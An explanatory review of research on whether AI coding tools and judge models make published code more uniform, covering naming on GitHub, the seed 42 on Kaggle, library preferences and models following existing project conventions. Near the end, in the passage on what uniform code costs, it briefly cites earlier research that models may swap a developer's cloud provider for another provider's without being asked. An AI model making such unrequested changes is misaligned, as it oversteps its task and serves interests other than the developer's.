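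Using several judges helps only if their tastes differ, because a majority vote strengthens a preference that the judges share. If three judges vote independently and pick the conventional program in 60%, 50% and 40% of mixed pairs, the majority picks it in 50%. But if all three pick it in 60%, the majority picks it in 64.8%, and one round of selection raises the conventional share from 70% to 76.2%, compared with 74.2% with a single such judge.

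Leaving style out of a rubric removes any instruction to reward convention, but it doesn't remove the judge's own preference. Claude Haiku still favored documented code after the prompt told it to ignore docstrings. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% by splitting the verdict into separate criteria. If this weakened a preference for familiar code by the same proportion, the judge would choose conventional code about 57% of the time instead of 60%, and the conventional share would still rise each round, but more slowly.

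## Whether published code is becoming more uniform

Judges could steer models towards familiar code without necessarily making published code more uniform, because developers edit what a model gives them and projects have their own habits. *Homogenization* means a measured fall in the variety of code across authors or projects. Programmers could converge on the same names, such as `member` instead of `m` in the fee functions; the same syntax, meaning the words and symbols on the page; the same libraries or programming language; or the same approach to a problem, such as a chain of conditions instead of a table.

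The average can change without code becoming more uniform. If every project made its names three letters longer, the average length would rise, but the projects would differ from each other as much as before.

### Names

In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the habits of language models in 22,074 GitHub repositories that belong to scientific papers from 2020 to the third quarter of 2025. In Python, the share of function names in snake_case (words separated by underscores, as in `entry_fee`) rose from 40.7% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Function names also grew longer. Fewer naming habits changed clearly in C and C++.

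The researchers then had six models solve programming-contest problems. The models' solutions used more snake_case and longer function names than people's solutions from before 2020, so published code has moved in the models' direction. But contest programmers write in a hurry and favor short names, which exaggerates the contrast. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the trends began before language models were widely used.

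Their figures describe averages and don't show a fall in variety. The share of function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% to 49.8%, which raised the chance that two names picked at random differ in this respect from 48.3% to 50.0%. Python code in their sample therefore became slightly more mixed on this one feature.

Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, measured variety directly. They sampled about 1.09 million public GitHub repositories created between January 2015 and September 2025 in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, Go and Rust. They described each repository by 27 numbers, nine each for the names of functions, parameters and variables. These include the average length, the share of names with a single letter and the share in snake_case or camelCase (as in `entryFee`). After scaling each number to run from 0 to 1, they computed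 the average distance between all pairs of the *n* repositories created in the same quarter and language:

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{r<s}\lVert z_r-z_s\rVert,$$

where $z_r$ is the list of 27 numbers for repository *r*. A lower *D* means that the repositories name things more alike.

For Python, *D* fell from 1.389 in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.115 in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 19.7%. The other five languages also had lower values in their latest quarters, but in TypeScript variety grew for years before it fell sharply, and in Rust it changed little. These declines are the best available evidence that published code is becoming more uniform in any respect.

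Tamura and Tsugawa analyzed the code as it stood when they downloaded it, mostly in late 2025, rather than when the repository was created. About 69% of the repositories created before 2025 were last changed within 30 days of creation. In the rest, developers may have added code years later. If they used AI tools to do so, their old projects would look more like new ones, which would hide part of the decline.

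To connect naming with language models, the researchers searched the commit messages (developers' notes on each change) of repositories created in September 2025 for ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot and DeepSeek. Repositories with a mention had longer names on average in all six languages. In Python, for example, function names averaged 16.0 characters with a mention and 13.7 without. Names in repositories with a mention also followed the usual pattern of their language more closely.

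| Language | Usual pattern for functions | Share with a mention | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | snake_case | 80.2% | 73.2% |
| Rust | snake_case | 77.9% | 66.0% |
| JavaScript | camelCase | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| TypeScript | camelCase | 74.4% | 60.9% |
| Go | camelCase | 93.8% | 88.6% |
| Java | camelCase | 85.6% | 77.8% |

AI tools therefore seem to strengthen the existing convention in each language instead of spreading one style across languages. However, a mention of an AI tool is a rough sign of use, because it may refer to a product that the software connects to, and many developers use a model without saying so.

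Only 4.0% of the new Python repositories had a mention, too few to explain the fall in variety. If those 4% were all written in exactly the average style and the rest stayed the same, the roughly 8% of pairs that include one of them would be about 30% closer, which would lower *D* by only 2% or 3%. Either far more developers used models than said so in their messages, or something else contributed.

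Local naming habits also survived while overall differences shrank. Tamura and Tsugawa linked two GitHub users whenever both had contributed to the same repository, and counted the steps between the owners of different repositories. In every language except Rust, naming generally became less similar as the distance between owners grew from one step to two to three. The same pattern held among recent repositories. Collaborators may name things alike because they influence each other, share code or work on similar projects.

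### Syntax and approach on Kaggle

Comparing whole programs, rather than just names, requires many solutions to the same task, since programs for different tasks differ anyway. Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning competitions, provides them. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analyzed 61,565 Python programs that contestants published for 285 competitions between 2019 and mid-2026.

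Burtch's first finding is that machine-learning programs with a fixed random seed increasingly use the same one, 42. The *seed* is the starting value for generating random numbers, and programmers often fix it so that others can reproduce their results. Any value would work, but many programmers chose 42 long before language models did, after a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, about 42% of the programs with a fixed seed used 42. By May 2026, 91.9% did.

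According to Burtch's text, the monthly rise roughly tripled from 0.31 to 0.92 percentage points, but in the results table 0.92 is the amount added to the earlier trend, which makes the new rise about 1.23 points a month. The larger figure fits the data better, since 42 months at that rate would lead from 42% to about 94%, while 0.92 points a month would lead to only 81%. A sample of machine-learning projects on GitHub showed the same acceleration and passed 70% in early 2026.

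To compare whole programs, Burtch removed comments and masked the seeds, then measured similarity in two ways. The first, TF-IDF, counts each word or symbol and each adjacent pair in a program, and gives more weight to those that few other programs contain. Two programs are similar by this measure if they use the same distinctive words in similar proportions. Replacing `member` with `v1` in the fee table would therefore make it less similar to the original, although it would still compute the same fees.

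The second measure uses Voyage code-3, a neural network trained for code search. It converts each program into 1,024 numbers, and programs that do similar things get similar numbers even if their wording differs. Burtch treats similar numbers as a sign of a similar approach. To test both measures, he built 25 artificial programs by combining five machine-learning methods with five naming schemes.

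| Pair of artificial programs | Distance by TF-IDF | Distance by Voyage |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different method, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The two measures clearly separate names from methods in these examples. Burtch applied them within each competition and summarized the results in two ways. One is the average distance between programs. The other, *effective rank*, estimates in how many independent ways the programs differ:

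$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the variation that lies along direction *k*. If the variation is spread evenly over 20 directions, the effective rank is 20. If nearly all of it lies along one, the rank is close to 1. The table gives the estimated level at the release of ChatGPT and the change in the monthly trend afterwards.

| Measure | Level at release | Change in monthly trend | 95% interval |
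|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, average distance | 0.777 | −0.0017 | −0.0029 to −0.0005 |
| TF-IDF, effective rank | 33.5 | −0.160 | −0.239 to −0.081 |
| Voyage, average distance | 0.556 | −0.0007 | −0.0021 to 0.0006 |
| Voyage, effective rank | 25.2 | +0.044 | −0.019 to 0.106 |

Contestants' programs became more alike in syntax. Over 42 months, the changes in trend lowered the average TF-IDF distance by about 9% and the TF-IDF rank by about 20%. The convergence was strongest in variable names, library names and the calls used for routine work such as loading and plotting data. It was concentrated among programs that were already conventional, while the most unusual ones stayed about as unusual as before.

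### Whether the second measure could miss a change

Burtch concludes that approaches have not become more alike, but a result that is not statistically significant doesn't rule out a real change. The interval for the change in average Voyage distance includes −0.0017, the drop that was significant for TF-IDF, so approaches could have converged as much as syntax did. At the interval's lower end, the distance would have fallen by about 16% in 42 months.

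The effective rank is more informative. Even at the lower end of its interval, the variety of approaches would have shrunk by only about 3%, compared with an estimated 20% for syntax. Calls to machine-learning algorithms, which reveal the method more directly, did not converge significantly either. A second search model, Cohere Embed v4, gave a similar result to Voyage. A collapse in the variety of methods on Kaggle is therefore unlikely, though a modest narrowing remains possible. Burtch also found somewhat smaller Voyage distances in competitions with more signs of AI use, which suggests some narrowing.

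A more important limitation for the question of unconventional code is that the artificial programs used five plainly different machine-learning methods, so the test doesn't show whether Voyage detects smaller differences in design. A network trained for code search should give the fee table and the chain of conditions very similar numbers, because both match the same searches. If every programmer switched from tables to chains, Voyage might barely register the change. TF-IDF would register the different words but wouldn't separate them from changes in names. So neither measure can show whether this kind of alternative is disappearing.

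Kaggle also rewards contestants for beating each other, which gives them a reason to try something different. A developer who only needs a working fee calculator has no such reason. Burtch suggests that people make the choices they care about themselves and leave the rest to the model, so approaches may converge where nobody specifies one. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) offers a hint of this, reporting that agents converged on the same designs when they wrote software libraries. The quick-start instructions for libraries by two models, Astra and Fable, are an example.

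### Libraries and languages

When a model chooses a library for a new project, the project may keep using it for years. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 short Python tasks without naming a library. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks, and the three most used were NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib for every model. Depending on the model, the reference solution did not use NumPy in up to 45% of the tasks where the model imported it.

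That figure is a weak measure of error, because a reference solution is only one good answer. The main prompt also told the models to use an external library, which could encourage unnecessary ones, although the preferences were similar under other prompts. The comparison of rival libraries is better evidence. Models used pandas in 58% of the tasks and never used Polars, a newer library for similar work that was gaining popularity on GitHub twice as fast. For a web server, they used the older Flask in 88% of responses and the newer FastAPI in 9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone produced two thirds of the FastAPI responses.

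Twist and colleagues also asked eight models to write the first code for five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react very fast. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model used Rust. The models could often name a better option than the language they used. Their top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations.

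These models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered isolated requests. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) found that agents that work inside a real project behave differently. They counted 3,988 different external libraries in 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents, and they present this as a sharp contrast with the narrow preferences in the earlier study.

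But the pull requests come from 1,832 projects, whose developers had already chosen most of the libraries. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a library that the project didn't already rely on. The variety may therefore reflect the projects rather than the agents' preferences. Twist and Zhang have no comparable sample of human pull requests, so they can't say whether agents choose more narrowly than people. A better test, proposed in the study plan *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), would record which library agents choose when several would do. The plan would count a preference as systematic if one library usually gets more than half of the choices.

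Developers who use AI may also try more libraries. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that higher rates of AI use were associated with more experimentation, measured by the libraries and combinations of libraries that a developer used. A flaw in the AI detector is a less likely explanation because the link was not significant in data from before generative AI, when any detected AI use had to be a false alarm. But developers as a group can still become more alike, even as each one tries more libraries, if the models suggest the same libraries to everybody.

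### Shared defaults and local precedent

A controlled experiment helps explain how wider uniformity and local habits can coexist. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI to add a feature to a small web application. The models could write each of six details in two ways that passed the tests. For example, they could name a variable `completed` or `is_completed`, and they could pick a label with or without a lookup table.

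When the researchers removed all comparable code from the project, all four models preferred the same option in each of the six cases. When every existing file used the opposite option, the models followed the files in 359 of 360 trials, partly because the instructions told them to follow existing conventions. When three files for the feature being extended used one option and three files for a parallel feature used the other, the models followed the first group in 96% of trials and the second in 4%.

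Existing code had a similar effect in *code_transformed*. When the models wrote Python solutions from the description alone, the average similarity to a human solution was 0.21 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they had that human solution to revise, it was 0.50 to 0.85.

These results suggest that models make new projects more alike and leave established ones mostly as they are. If a club already keeps its prices in tables, an agent will probably add another table, but if 100 clubs start from nothing, their agents may well all make the same choice. Tamura and Tsugawa grouped repositories by creation date, so their latest groups consist of new projects, where shared defaults should have the most effect.

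### What could have caused the convergence

These trends could have at least four causes: code generated by models, formatting tools and shared templates, a change in who publishes code, and the use of models to judge code. The evidence is strongest for generated code, because the experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that different models share defaults, and the trends in naming and syntax steepened after such models became popular.

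Burtch also looked for a link within the Kaggle data by training a classifier to recognize comments written by language models and using its score as a sign of AI use. Competitions where the share of AI-labeled programs was ten percentage points higher had an average TF-IDF distance 0.017 lower. For the same contestant and competition, programs with the highest score were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use the seed 42 than programs with the lowest.

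Even if every contestant had moved from the lowest score to the highest, this would account for much less than the roughly 50-point rise in the use of 42. The score misses people who use a model and delete its comments, so the true effect may be larger. Contestants also copy habits from each other, and the use of 42 was already rising before ChatGPT. None of these studies randomly assigned AI tools to some developers, so they don't show how much of the convergence the tools caused.

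Formatting tools can explain uniform layout but not most of these results. *Poison with Style* (2026) reports that 68% of the top 100 Python repositories on GitHub require contributors to follow a code style. But a formatter only changes spaces and line breaks, so it wouldn't lengthen a function's name or set a seed to 42. Related tools called linters can enforce snake_case, so stricter rules could explain part of the change in naming patterns. The 68% figure is from a single point in time, though, so it doesn't show that enforcement increased after 2023.

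Shared templates are harder to exclude. Burtch left out programs that contestants had openly copied from others. Near-duplicates made up 5.1% of submissions and became rarer after ChatGPT's release, and removing them barely changed the result. Tamura and Tsugawa excluded direct copies of repositories and folders of generated code, but developers who start from the same tutorial or project template would still make the sample more uniform.

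A change in who publishes code could also look like a change in style. AI tools help beginners publish code, and beginners may rely on a model for everything. To check this, Burtch followed contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT. Their average TF-IDF distance from other contestants fell by 0.032 by the first half of 2026, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation. The overall trend implies a fall of about 0.07, so newcomers could explain some of it, although the two estimates come from different calculations. Tamura and Tsugawa did not follow the same owners over time, so this explanation remains possible for naming on GitHub.

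No study isolates the effect of judge models on the uniformity of published code. A judge could affect published code by reviewing it once it is finished or, earlier, by helping to train the model that wrote it. The evidence on reviewing counts against a large role. The syntax of Kaggle contestants' code converged even though Kaggle ranks them by the accuracy of their predictions, so no judge has to approve their style. Reviews by AI products also came too late to start the decline in naming variety. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that such reviews were still rare in early 2025, when the decline was well under way in Python.

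Training on judges' verdicts can narrow what a model writes, and the model's shared defaults would then carry the judge's preference into published code. But the same defaults could come from the public code that models learned from, or from fine-tuning on the answers of a few other models. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one with a judge's reward and one without, and assign them at random to developers. If the projects written with the first copy were more alike, the judge's reward would be the cause.

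### What uniform code costs

Uniform code can spread faults, because a mistake in the code a model writes by default recurs wherever developers accept it. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a detector of AI-generated code on the top 1,000 GitHub repositories and on more than 7,000 code changes linked to known security flaws. They report nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects, which they attribute to the use of the same models.

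The detector may partly have learned to tell old code from new, because its examples of human code date from 2008 to 2010 while its examples of AI code come from recent models. It could then label a modern insecure snippet as AI-generated when people had copied it from a website. The repetition is a risk whoever wrote the code, but it is less certain that models wrote it.

A second kind of evidence comes from Kaggle, where contestants see their scores on one part of the test data during a competition but are ranked on another part. Programs that suit only the first part lose accuracy on the second. Severe losses shared by many contestants were about twice as common in the competitions with the most uniform programs, but typical competitions with uniform programs did no worse than others. Burtch calls this an association rather than a causal effect, because some tasks may both limit the choice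 of methods and make such losses likely.

Bias toward familiar libraries mostly limits the use of alternatives indirectly. If models never suggest Polars, developers have fewer chances to discover it, and fewer users means less public code for later models to learn from. Twist and colleagues warn of such a cycle but did not observe it. Models also need time to learn about any new library, so a study at a single point in time can't distinguish a lasting preference from a delay in learning. According to the overview in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026), earlier research found that models may also replace the cloud service in a developer's existing code with another provider's without being asked.

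### What uniform code saves

The clearest benefit of uniformity is easier reading, since programmers in the experiment by Casalnuovo and colleagues understood predictable code more easily. The move towards longer names may also help, since an experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues, cited by Tamura and Tsugawa, found that shorter names take longer to understand. But that benefit comes from better names, and would remain even if projects named things differently from one another.

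Xu and colleagues also report that a standard index of maintainability rose in GitHub code after early 2023. The index is a formula based on the length and complexity of a program. One version also gives up to 50 points for comments, so a project can raise its score by including more of the comments that models tend to write, whether or not the code becomes easier to change.

Uniform code should also help programmers move between projects. Tamura and Tsugawa suggest that consistent names make coordination easier, and Twist and colleagues argue that common libraries make code more compatible and prototyping faster. Both claims are plausible, but neither study measured how quickly programmers become productive in an unfamiliar project.

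Teams can keep some of these benefits without accepting every default. Zhu and colleagues tested rules that required an agent to depart from the existing code in four open-source projects. Adding such a rule to the agent's instruction file raised the number of trials that both worked and followed the rule from 0 to 117 out of 120. A club that wants its prices in a table can say so in one line. The rule helps only if someone on the team already knows about the alternative, and a developer who has seen only chains of conditions is unlikely to write such a rule.
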